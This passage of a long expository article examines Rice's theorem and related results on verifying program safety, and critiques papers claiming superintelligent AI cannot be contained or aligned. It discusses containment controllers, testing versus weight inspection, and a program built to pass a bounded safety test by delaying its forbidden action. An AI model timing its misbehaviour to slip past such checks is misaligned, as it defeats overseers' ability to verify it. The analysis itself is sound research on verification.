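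The proof of Rice's theorem does not apply here, because a program that simulates an arbitrary program e may need more than m bits. Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms to classify all 2,744 deterministic three-state models exactly, and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden operation and 894 do.

The method becomes useless as memory grows, since each additional bit doubles the number of configurations. With 64 bits, a computer that executes a billion steps per second would need about 585 years to run 2^64 steps. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which gives 2^8192 configurations, a number with 2,467 digits. The question is still decidable because an algorithm exists, even though the algorithm would take too long to run.

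### The cost of always being right

Whether a program opens the safe within T steps on input 0 is decidable, because one can run the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that any checker D that always answers this question correctly, even one that reads the code instead of running it, must on some programs take nearly as long as running them.

For each T, Pérez-Acle constructs a program d_T that runs D on itself:

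```
input x
me := the index of this program
if D(me, T) = 1:
    open_safe
return 0
```

Kleene's recursion theorem makes the second line possible. D returns 1 to mean that the program will not open the safe within T steps. If D returns 1 early enough, d_T opens the safe within T steps and D is wrong. If D returns 0, d_T never opens the safe and D is wrong again. So D can be right only if it answers too late for d_T to open the safe within T steps.

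Suppose that T is 1,000,000 and that each step of D takes ten steps when d_T simulates it. If D needs only 1,000 steps to judge d_T, then d_T has the answer at about step 10,000 and has plenty of time to do the opposite. To be right, D has to take about 100,000 steps. In general, if D takes t steps on d_T, then

c_D · g(t + ℓ_T) ≥ T − c₀.

Here ℓ_T is the length of the input that D receives, g describes how much simulation slows a program down, and c_D and c₀ are constants.

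The theorem assumes a general-purpose language in which programs can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so g is a polynomial. On standard models of a computer with random-access memory, g can be linear, and D's running time then has to grow in proportion to T. The theorem also assumes that programs can refer to their own code with little overhead, so the length of d_T grows with the number of digits in T, not with T itself. So no checker that is always right can run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T.

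Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against the program d_T written for it, with time limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated d_T for all T steps was right every time, but took T + 1 steps. One that simulated T/2 steps was wrong at every time limit, because d_T opened the safe about three steps after the halfway point. Checkers that searched the code for the forbidden operation or classified programs by length were also wrong every time.

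So if a check before execution is always much faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation, it must give a wrong answer or no answer on some programs. This bound applies to the worst case and does not limit the average time. It also leaves open whether someone else could supply a short proof that makes the answer easy to check. Pérez-Acle notes that if such proofs existed for both answers, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast algorithm can check.

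Corollary 4.1 applies these ideas to programs with m bits of memory. Such a program opens the safe within 2^m steps or not at all, so asking whether it ever opens the safe is the same as asking whether it does so within T = 2^m steps. According to part (a), a checker that is always right for this time limit needs on the order of 2^m steps on some program whose code is roughly m bits long. But that program may need far more than m bits of memory, because it simulates D, so the result does not rule out a faster method for programs that stay within m bits of memory.

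Part (b) does concern those programs. Let D be a checker that is always right about whether programs with m bits of memory ever open the safe. A program P can run D on P's own code and then do the opposite of what D predicts. P needs as much memory as D uses, plus an overhead proportional to the length of D's code. If the total were at most m bits, P would be one of the programs D has to judge, and D would be wrong about it. So D must use more than m bits minus the overhead. If m is 8,000 and the overhead is 1,000 bits, D must use more than 7,000 bits. Pérez-Acle summarises this by saying that a checker cannot be smaller than the programs it judges, which is slightly too strong because of the overhead. If D's code is longer than m bits, the overhead may exceed m, in which case the bound rules nothing out.

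Simulation comes fairly close to this memory limit. It takes about 2m bits, half for a copy of the program's configuration and half for a counter that goes up to 2^m.

### Circuits

Boolean circuits are an even more restricted kind of program. A circuit takes a fixed number n of input bits and computes one output bit with gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Every question about the function it computes can be decided by trying all 2^n inputs. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan therefore looked for an analogue of Rice's theorem that replaces "undecidable" with "computationally hard".

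The analogue cannot cover every nontrivial extensional property. "Outputs 1 when all the input bits are 0" is extensional and nontrivial, but evaluating the circuit once decides it, just as one run decides "f(0) = 1" for a total program. Borchert and Stephan considered counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Each counting property corresponds to a set A of natural numbers, and a circuit has the property if that number of inputs is in A. Like Rice's properties of sets of outputs, a counting property does not depend on which input leads to which output.

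Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, restate the main result that if A is neither empty nor the set of all natural numbers, its counting property is UP-hard. UP is the class of problems in NP whose "yes" instances each have exactly one valid proof. UP-hard means that a fast method for the counting property would give a fast method for every problem in UP.

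The argument starts with an instance of a UP problem and a circuit that reads a possible proof and outputs 1 if it is valid. This circuit accepts one input if the answer is yes and none if it is no. Since A is neither empty nor everything, there is a number k such that exactly one of k and k + 1 is in A. If we add k extra inputs that the circuit always accepts, it accepts k + 1 inputs if the answer is yes and k if it is no, so deciding the counting property answers the original question. For "the number of accepted inputs is prime", k can be 1, because 2 is prime and 1 is not. The numbers k and k + 1 play the same role as the two programs in the proof of Rice's theorem, one with the property and one without.

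Unlike Rice's theorem, this result is conditional. It shows that counting properties are at least as hard as the problems in UP, but if all of those problems have fast algorithms, a counting property might have one too.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthened the result to cover problems whose "yes" instances may have several valid proofs, up to a constant number. They attach extra accepted inputs to each possible group of proofs, choosing how many so that the total is on the correct side of a boundary of A however many proofs there are.

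They also ask whether the result extends to a larger class, SPP. In an SPP problem, the number of accepting runs of a nondeterministic machine is a known power of 2 for a "no" and one more than that for a "yes". They show that the result does not extend to SPP for some counting properties unless all SPP problems can be solved quickly with the help of an NP solver, which they consider unlikely. One example is the property "accepts no inputs", because a single question to an NP solver decides it. But they prove that a counting property is SPP-hard if infinitely many numbers are in A, infinitely many are outside it, and a polynomial-time algorithm can certify both facts.

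## One procedure for all programs

Restricting the class of programs can make a property decidable, and the smallest useful class contains a single program. Compare two statements about a property:

- No verifier is right about every program.
- For every program, some verifier is right about it.

Rice's theorem rules out a single verifier that correctly decides a nontrivial extensional property for all programs. It does not rule out choosing a different verifier for each program, since for any property and any single program, either `return 1` or `return 0` gives the right answer.

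### Single systems and finite lists

For any finite list of programs, there is also a program that gives the correct answers. Three programs have eight possible tables of yes-or-no answers, and a short program can store the correct one. The same is true for a list of every program written so far. Rice's theorem therefore implies nothing about whether a particular system is safe, or whether someone can prove that it is.

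Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, also conclude that undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program is safe. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes the same distinction, asking whether certainty about an arbitrary machine is possible while granting that proofs about some systems may well be.

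Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, conflates deciding a property for one fixed program with deciding it for all programs. The paper cites Rice's theorem as one of the obstacles to an algorithm that decides whether "a fixed AGI" satisfies a fixed safety property. But its formal definition describes a verifier that receives an arbitrary index, and Rice's theorem applies only to that verifier. For one fixed system, either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct, so the question is decidable. The paper partly concedes this in a later corollary, under which safety is decidable for any single finite structure.

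*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (Buono, 2026) makes a subtler version of the mistake. Its example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Every problem in NP translates quickly into SAT, so a program x that solved SAT in polynomial time would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. Buono infers that a certificate for x would contain an implicit decider covering many different programs, and that Rice's theorem therefore forbids the certificate. But the certificate would settle only one further statement, that fast algorithms exist for all of NP. It would not help anyone determine whether an unrelated program y solves SAT. Rice's theorem does not apply, because the certificate would not provide a decider for arbitrary programs.

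For each number k, some table correctly records which programs of at most k characters ever open the safe. Pérez-Acle points out that no algorithm can produce the correct table for every k. With such an algorithm, we could decide whether any given program ever opens the safe by counting its characters, producing the table for that length and looking the program up.

To build the table for programs with at most k characters, we would only need to know how many of them ever open the safe. If the number were 5,000, we could run all of them on all inputs in parallel until 5,000 had opened it, and conclude that the rest never will. So no algorithm can compute this number from k either, although the number is fixed for each k.

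### A fixed program with varying inputs

Fixing the program does not help if the question still has infinitely many instances. Consider the program OPENER:

```
input e, n
z := run(e, n)
open_safe
return 0
```

OPENER is a single, readable four-line program that opens the safe on input (e, n) exactly when program e halts on n. A procedure that could determine, for every e and n, whether OPENER opens the safe would decide the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

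Whether OPENER opens the safe on at least one input is a single question, and the answer is yes, because some programs halt. Whether it opens the safe on input (17, 4) is also a single question, so either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. The undecidable problem is to determine, for every input, whether OPENER opens the safe on that input.

For some other fixed programs, the halting problem is decidable even when the input varies. HALF, for example, halts on exactly the even numbers. OPENER's halting problem is undecidable because OPENER runs whatever program it receives as input. A web browser that runs scripts from the pages it loads is similar, if we ignore memory limits.

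### A right answer without a proof

The constant verifiers show that a correct answer exists, but not which answer it is. Until recently, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a good example. Either `return 1` or `return 0` correctly answered whether it was true, but nobody knew which. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the AI system Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof established that `return 1` had been the correct program all along.

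Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" if it has an available derivation in a formal system. They require the system to be consistent, its proofs to be mechanically checkable, and the system to be chosen before the statement. Without the last condition, anyone could assure any statement by adding it as an axiom. A program that has passed every test but has no proof of safety is like what they call a "lucky guesser", in that it may be safe but its safety is not assured.

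A finite proof can cover infinitely many steps. Here is a program that never opens the safe:

```
input x
y := 1
while y ≠ 1000:
    y := y + 2
open_safe
return 0
```

The program runs forever without repeating a state, so neither a long test run nor a search for repeated states would show that it never opens the safe. But y is odd when the loop begins, and adding 2 keeps it odd. The program opens the safe only after y reaches 1000, which is even, so the safe never opens. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual form of a safety proof. It relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. We can check each of these conditions from the code without tracing a run.

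### A safe program that a proof system misses

In any sound proof system, some safe programs have no proof. Let `check(p, c)` be a program that always halts and returns 1 if c is a valid certificate that program p never opens the safe. The certificate could be a formal proof, coded as a number. Call the system sound if only safe programs have certificates. The set of programs with certificates is semi-decidable, since we can try c = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the set of safe programs is not. So every sound system lacks a certificate for at least one safe program. There must be infinitely many such programs, because if there were finitely many, we could add them to the system as a list and get a sound system with none missing.

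Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10 constructs a particular safe program that the system misses. Call it SEEKER:

```
input x
me := the index of this program
c := 0
while check(me, c) ≠ 1:
    c := c + 1
open_safe
return 0
```

Suppose SEEKER has a certificate. Then its search finds one after finitely many steps and SEEKER opens the safe, so the system has certified an unsafe program and is not sound. Therefore, in a sound system, SEEKER has no certificate. Its search never ends and it never opens the safe, so it is a safe program that the system cannot certify.

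SEEKER consists of the text of `check` and a fixed amount of extra code, so it is not much longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple sound checkers. One certified programs whose text did not contain the forbidden operation, and another certified programs that halted within 1,000 steps without performing it. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code added 938 to 949. None of the checkers certified its own SEEKER, and none of the four SEEKERs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

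The construction adapts to other rules, though one published version needs a correction. For the rule that a program must answer every input, Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a certificate for itself, loops forever if it finds one and returns 0 otherwise. As written, the program never returns 0, because an unsuccessful search never ends. The argument works if the program checks only the first n candidate certificates on input n. A certificate would make the program loop on all large enough inputs, so a sound system has no certificate for it, and the program returns 0 on every input.

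Anyone who believes that the proof system is sound can conclude that SEEKER is safe, but the system itself cannot prove this. If it could prove its own soundness and formalize the argument above, it would certify SEEKER, and SEEKER would open the safe. Kang and Kim cite the general result behind this, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger system could take the soundness of the first as an axiom and certify SEEKER, but it could not certify a version of SEEKER written for the stronger system.

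Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, build a theorem about AI on the same gap. Their AI system A judges whether programs always halt. It may answer "don't know", and it is accurate, meaning that its other answers are never wrong. In the toy language, their counterexample amounts to the following program, G:

```
input p, t
if t is not a complete record of A's run on p:
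    return 0
if A's answer in t is not "always halts":
    return 0
return run(p, p, t) + 1
```

G always halts, because checking the record always finishes, and G reaches its last line only if A has answered that p always halts, which is true since A is accurate. Suppose that A answers "always halts" about G, and let t be the record of that run. On input (G, t), G then returns one more than its own output on (G, t), which is impossible. So A never gives the correct answer about G, although anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always halts.

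G reads a finished record instead of running A, so the argument still works if A sometimes runs forever. It also works if A uses randomness, because any answer with a positive probability has some possible record. In another version, A only has to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probability of halting is within 0.25 of the true one. For any such A that always halts, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains.

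Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system cannot match human reasoning, and they define matching it as solving every instance that a human can provably solve. The mathematics is correct, but it does not require a human. The person proves that G halts from the premise that A is accurate, and a second machine with that premise could write the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from older arguments that human minds surpass all machines.

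### Short programs that encode open problems

SEEKER is an artificial program, but some quite ordinary-looking programs are also hard to certify. Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

```
input x
n := 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n := n + 2
open_safe
return 0
```

Testing whether n is the sum of two primes takes finitely many steps, so every line of the program is straightforward. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproved. Either the constant verifier that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is still right about this program.

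Pérez-Acle ran bounded tests on the program with limits from 10 to a million steps, and it passed them all. A control program, which searched for a square of at least one million, failed at step 1,001. The tests could therefore detect violations, but only those that occurred within the step limit.

Changing "the sum of two primes" in the loop condition to "the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors", counting repeated factors, gives a program that has since been proved safe. The modified program is safe if every even number above 2 is such a sum. This is a weaker condition than Goldbach's, because a prime has one prime factor, but it too was an open problem. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved that all sufficiently large even numbers meet it, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), the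 AI model GPT-6 Astra proved it for every even number above 2 in September 2026 without that assumption, in a proof checked in Lean.

Programs like these can move from unknown to certified whenever someone finds a proof, but a sound system can never find one for its own SEEKER. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because each proof covers only one program or one family of programs.

### What the theorem demands of a verifier

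The verifier in Rice's theorem has to meet four demands on every program. It always halts, it never abstains, it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and it never rejects a program that has it. Dropping any one of the four makes a verifier possible. For the property "never opens the safe", each verifier in this table meets all the demands but one:

| Verifier | Demand it fails |
| --- | --- |
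| Run the program on all inputs in parallel and reject it if the safe opens | Always halts |
| Certify if the text does not contain `open_safe`; reject if the safe opens within 1,000 steps on input 0; otherwise answer "don't know" | Never abstains |
| Certify if the text does not contain `open_safe`; otherwise reject | Never rejects a safe program |
| Reject if the safe opens within 1,000 steps on input 0; otherwise certify | Never certifies an unsafe program |

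A verifier that may run forever can do more than the one in the first row by alternating between looking for a violation and looking for a certificate. It answers correctly about every unsafe program and every program that has a certificate, and runs forever only on safe programs without one, such as SEEKER. If it may also revise its answer, it can output "safe" at once and change this to "unsafe" if it later finds a violation. Its final answer is always right, but there is no general way to tell whether its current answer is final.

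Abstaining and rejecting safe programs have much the same practical effect, since a user who runs only certified programs treats "don't know" as a no. Type systems in programming languages work this way, rejecting programs that might apply an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying a word by a number. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes x and applies x to itself. The function is not an error, but common type systems reject it because the type of x would have to contain itself. Programmers accept occasional false rejections because they can usually rewrite the program in a form that passes.

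Testing does not meet the last demand in the table, and Kang and Kim prove that cleverer testing cannot meet it either. They consider a procedure in which a proposer suggests inputs that might break the program, a checker tries each one, and a stopping rule limits the number of attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the procedure declares the program safe. An "unsafe" verdict is always correct because the checker has found a violation, so the only mistakes are unsafe programs declared safe. There must be infinitely many of these, since a lookup table could correct any finite number. The proof assumes only that the proposer and the stopping rule are programs that always halt, so it applies equally to a fixed list of inputs and to an AI model trained on every known attack. A better proposer still finds more violations in the same number of attempts.

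Some tools can issue false certificates, but only of a known kind. *Software is infrastructure* describes "soundiness", the practice of analysing most of a language cautiously while making specific, well-defined exceptions. In the toy language, for example, an analyser might assume that `run` never returns 1000. Its certificates would then be reliable for every program that satisfies this assumption.

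Allowing a verifier to make random errors does not avoid Rice's theorem if the errors must be rare on every program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a verifier flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3 on each program, then some verifier without coins is always right. The second verifier simulates the first for s steps on every possible sequence of s coin flips, and records the share of sequences that leads to each answer. It repeats this for larger and larger s, and returns the first answer whose share exceeds one half. The right answer's share eventually does, while the wrong answer's share never exceeds one third. Rice's theorem rules out the second verifier, so it also rules out the first. This argument does not apply to a verifier that is right about 99% of some collection of programs, because its errors fall on particular programs and the theorem does not restrict how common those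 programs are.

### Random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how common they are among random programs. He generated 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all, for a simple machine that can do basic arithmetic, jump, publish values and perform the forbidden operation. A bounded test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then. Because he also needed the true answers, he counted only programs whose runs halted, repeated a state or met some other condition that settled whether they would ever perform the forbidden operation.

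Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved early. With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample. Raising the limit to 16 steps reduced that share to 2.9%, and raising it to 32 reduced it to 0.2%. With a limit of 64 steps, the test missed two programs in the whole sample, and with 128 or more it missed none.

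Under the confidentiality rule, by contrast, the test wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, at every limit from 64 steps up. The programs it still got wrong at 1,024 steps all published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one sequence was longer than the other, so more time did not help.

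These figures describe random strings of instructions, and Pérez-Acle does not offer them as estimates for deployed AI agents. People write software for a purpose, and it is usually far longer than 24 instructions. The experiment also left out programs whose true status it could not settle, which may well include those hardest to classify with a bounded test. None of the random programs was designed to pass the test. A program designed to pass could count down from d before performing the forbidden operation, which it would then perform at step 2d + 3. With d = 63 that is step 129, so a 128-step test would permit the program.

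## Arguments that AI safety cannot be verified

Several authors use Rice's theorem, or the reduction behind it, to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. Six questions help to test such an argument:

1. Does the property depend only on behaviour? Behaviour can mean the function a program computes or, in Pérez-Acle's version of the theorem, its visible actions. If anything else matters, the argument needs another theorem or its own reduction.
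2. Do both kinds of program, those with the property and those without it, occur in the class under discussion?
3. Does the class contain the programs that the reduction builds? These simulate an arbitrary program and change their behaviour if it halts.
4. Must one verifier answer for all of these programs, exactly?
5. Are time, memory and inputs unbounded?
6. Does the conclusion concern deciding, or has it become one about building or preventing? Someone who can't tell which programs are safe may still be able to write a safe one.

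The arguments below came from an editor's suggestions and one search for preprints on Rice's theorem and verifying alignment (whether an AI system behaves as people intend). They are not a systematic sample, so a mistake that is common among them may be rarer elsewhere.

### Harm and the halting problem

The argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) drew wide press coverage. The paper describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. A procedure `Harm(R, D)` must determine whether running R on D would harm humans. Another procedure, `Control(R, D)`, blocks the run if `Harm` returns yes and allows it otherwise.

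To prove that no program can compute `Harm`, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

```
input T, I
execute T on I
execute HarmHumans
```

Executing T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans on input (T, I) exactly when T halts on I, so a program for `Harm` would decide the halting problem.

This proof is correct. HaltHarm is essentially OPENER, the program that runs whatever it receives and then opens the safe. The reduction is direct, so it works whether or not causing harm is an extensional property. It also covers every method of checking, so Alfonseca and colleagues did not need to assume that a solution would have to simulate R on D. A checker can sometimes settle the question by reading the code instead, for example if no line of R can cause harm.

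The theorem is about all pairs of a program and an input. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can be any input for one, and that R's language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for such a machine. This does not follow, because some harmless programs satisfy the same assumption. Here is one, CALCULATOR:

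```
input e, n
z := run(e, n)
return z
```

Suppose opening the safe is the only way to do harm, and `run` skips any `open_safe` instruction in the program it simulates. CALCULATOR can simulate every program, and its language contains `open_safe`, but it never opens the safe. A verifier that always answers "harmless" is right about CALCULATOR on every input.

Part of the argument still holds if the inputs vary. An assistant that obeys every instruction of the form "run program e on input n, and open the safe when it finishes" behaves like OPENER, so no procedure can determine, for every instruction, whether it will open the safe. If an assistant refuses all instructions to open the safe, this undecidability does not arise, even if the assistant can run any program. The argument requires a computable way to turn each pair (e, n) into an input on which the machine does harm exactly when e halts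 on n. Alfonseca and colleagues provide one for HaltHarm, but not for superintelligent machines in general.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the related objection that engineers want to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and have succeeded even with an operating system. It adds that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. This reply is less convincing for coding agents, whose work includes running programs that users supply, but a time limit helps. If the assistant abandons every program after a million steps, we can find out whether a given instruction will make it open the safe by running the program for that many steps.

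Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem itself only to argue further that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. They state the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, with "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. This common misquotation omits the condition that the property be extensional, meaning that it depends only on the machine's behaviour. Their claim therefore needs a reason to think that superintelligence is extensional, and they give none. They also list the undecidability of whether two machines halt on the same inputs as a consequence of the theorem. That question is about pairs of machines, so the theorem applies only once we fix one of them.

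The phrase "cannot be contained" in the title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper claims more than their theorem proves. They define a successful control strategy as one that blocks harmful runs and allows all others. A controller that allows a run only when it has a proof that the run is harmless fails this definition, because it blocks some harmless runs. But it never lets a harmful run through, which is what most people would mean by containment. They also write that the best case is a small but positive error rate, which is true only if blocking a harmless run counts as an error.

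The Max Planck Society's announcement of the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, also claims more in its headline than in its text. The text claims only that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. It quotes Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, as calling a containment algorithm unusable because nobody could tell whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain one. A deadline solves that problem, because an operator can block the run if the algorithm has not answered within an hour.

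Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that people can still predict whether some programs halt, even though the halting problem is undecidable in general. Their example is the busy beaver, an n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and prints as many symbols as any such machine can before halting. No algorithm recognises busy beavers for every n, but a method may exist for each particular n. The five-state case was still open when they wrote, and an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

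### Idealised transformers

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies Rice's theorem more carefully. Agarwal gives each system an alignment score and calls the system aligned if the score is high enough. The ideal verifier is sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. Part of Agarwal's first theorem covers Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Agarwal checks both conditions of Rice's theorem before applying it. The score depends only on the function the system computes, and a system that always outputs 1 is aligned while one that always outputs 0 is misaligned. Therefore, no verifier that always halts can be both sound and complete for the whole class.

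Agarwal defines the score to depend only on the function, which limits what "alignment" can mean. A score that accounted for delays, or for whether a system reports its beliefs honestly, might not depend only on the function.

The class also has to contain the programs the reduction builds. For this, Agarwal cites four papers on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, including *Attention is Turing-complete* by Pérez and colleagues. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so to simulate a long computation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The proofs therefore let the text grow without limit, and some also let the network's numbers have any number of digits. Deployed models have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take into account at once) and fixed numerical precision.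 Agarwal states that these models are not Turing-complete in the sense Rice's theorem requires, and exempts them from this part of the result.

Even for idealised transformers, the result concerns every possible setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the reduction, the weights are set by hand so that the network simulates program 17 on input 4 and misbehaves if the simulation finishes. Someone verifying only the networks that a particular training method produces may never encounter such a network. To extend the result to that case, one would have to show that the training method can produce such networks too.

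For deployed models, Agarwal relies instead on a result about feedforward ReLU networks, which pass numbers through layers of weighted sums and replace negative values with zero. According to Agarwal, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete for specifications made of linear inequalities. Unless P = NP, an exact verifier that handles all such networks and specifications therefore needs more than polynomial time in the worst case. This result concerns running time rather than undecidability, and Agarwal lists exact solvers that work on moderately sized networks.

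Agarwal extends the hardness result to "any non-trivial alignment property", which is too broad. For example, the property of outputting at least 0.5 when every input is zero is nontrivial and depends only on the function the network computes, but evaluating the network once is enough to check it. Some nontrivial properties of Boolean circuits are similarly easy to decide.

### Testing a system and reading it

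Agarwal's second theorem relies on the limits of testing, not on Rice's theorem. A verifier running in polynomial time can test a system on only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system gives the same outputs as an aligned one on all those inputs. Agarwal infers that the verifier must give both systems the same verdict, so it either certifies the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

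That inference is correct for a tester who sees only outputs. But under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, and the two systems have different weights. A verifier that reads the weights can tell the systems apart without finding an input on which their outputs differ.

Agarwal's running example illustrates this. Each system has a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 agree on every input up to 0.04 and every input above 0.06, so tests on those inputs cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast.

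A tester who cannot read θ can still use a single test, input 0.05, to judge every system correctly except one where θ is exactly 0.05, because a system outputs 1 on that input exactly when θ is below 0.05. Agarwal proves that a tester with n tests can miss a whole interval of aligned systems, but the proof relies on moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tester has chosen the inputs. A tester who knows the boundary in advance can put a test there.

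This theorem also conflicts with the result of Katz and colleagues. If P = NP, the problem they studied has an exact polynomial-time algorithm that reads the weights. For linear specifications, that algorithm would be a sound, complete and tractable verifier. Agarwal argues that completeness would still fail in this case because the verifier can make only finitely many tests, but a verifier that works from the weights would not need to make any.

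Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The property to verify is that the network's output is at least 0.5 everywhere on a certain square. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that computes a range of possible values for each layer, certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area but failed at 64% and above. For the full square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

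Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts. But interval bound propagation uses the weights and runs no tests, and it fails here because its ranges are too wide. An exact check of this network would be quick. The 32 hidden units divide the plane along at most 32 lines into at most 529 regions, and the output is linear on each region. The output's minimum on the square is therefore at a corner of one of the pieces that those lines cut the square into. The network may also actually violate the property somewhere, since Agarwal reports 95% accuracy on a grid of points. In that case, not certifying the full square was correct.

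Agarwal asks whether we could ever know that an AI system is aligned, and contrasts alignment with sorting, where we can prove that an algorithm puts every list in order. Yet sorting correctly is also a nontrivial extensional property that covers infinitely many inputs, so by Rice's theorem no verifier can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. People could still prove merge sort correct because they had to deal with only one program. If alignment is harder to prove than sorting, the reason must be something other than Rice's theorem, such as the difficulty of defining alignment or the size of the networks.

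*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) restates Agarwal's result accurately, but uses it to argue that alignment is "not solvable". A theorem about recognising aligned systems does not show that nobody can build one. The paper also has arguments that do not involve Rice's theorem, for example that training optimises imperfect stand-ins for what people want.

### Systems that modify themselves

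Gumbau Mezquita states Rice's theorem correctly, in terms of index sets, and notes that the theorem does not cover structural properties such as having at most 100 states. He then extends it to systems that rewrite themselves. He represents the rewriting as a program, `modify`, that always halts, takes the index of a system and returns the index of its next version. He asks whether the next version of a safe system is also safe.

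His Theorem 7 concerns the set of programs that `modify` preserves, meaning that the current and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. It has these hypotheses:

- Safety is an extensional property that the nowhere-defined function lacks.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- The next version of a program for the nowhere-defined function is also unsafe.
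- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

The first two make the set extensional. The third puts every program for the nowhere-defined function in the set, and the fourth puts some program outside it, so the set is nontrivial. The set is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem, and the proof is correct.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws the corollary that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. His own example refutes this. He calls a program safe if it halts on every input, and lets `modify` keep the program's output on input 0 and make it run forever on all other inputs. The next version is then never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The set in Theorem 7 is still undecidable, but only because we may not know whether the current version is safe, and the corollary assumes that we do.

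For other choices of `modify`, the corollary is true. Call a program safe if it returns an even number on input 0, and let the next version return on input y whatever the current version returns on y + 1. All the hypotheses hold. For instance, `return y` is safe, but its next version, `return y + 1`, is not. Now consider this program:

```
input y
if y = 0:
    return 0
z := run(17, 4)
return 0
```

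This program is safe, since it returns 0 on input 0. On input 0, its next version does what this program does on input 1, so the next version returns 0 if program 17 halts on 4 and runs forever otherwise. An algorithm that could always predict whether the next version is safe, even if only for programs that are safe now, would decide the halting problem.

The same `modify` is a counterexample to a broader claim by Gumbau Mezquita, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing the function it computes. Starting from the program `return 2*y`, `modify` produces a version that returns 2(y + 1), then one that returns 2(y + 2), and so on. Each version computes a new function, but all of them return an even number on input 0. This is a short proof that every future version is safe, even though the system never stops changing.

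Requiring equivalent programs to have equivalent next versions also excludes many ordinary edits. FRANK and CONTRARY, the two programs that report whether a number is even, computed different functions after a programmer made the same change to one line of each. A system that edits its own code line by line can violate the requirement in the same way, and Theorem 7 does not apply to a system that does.

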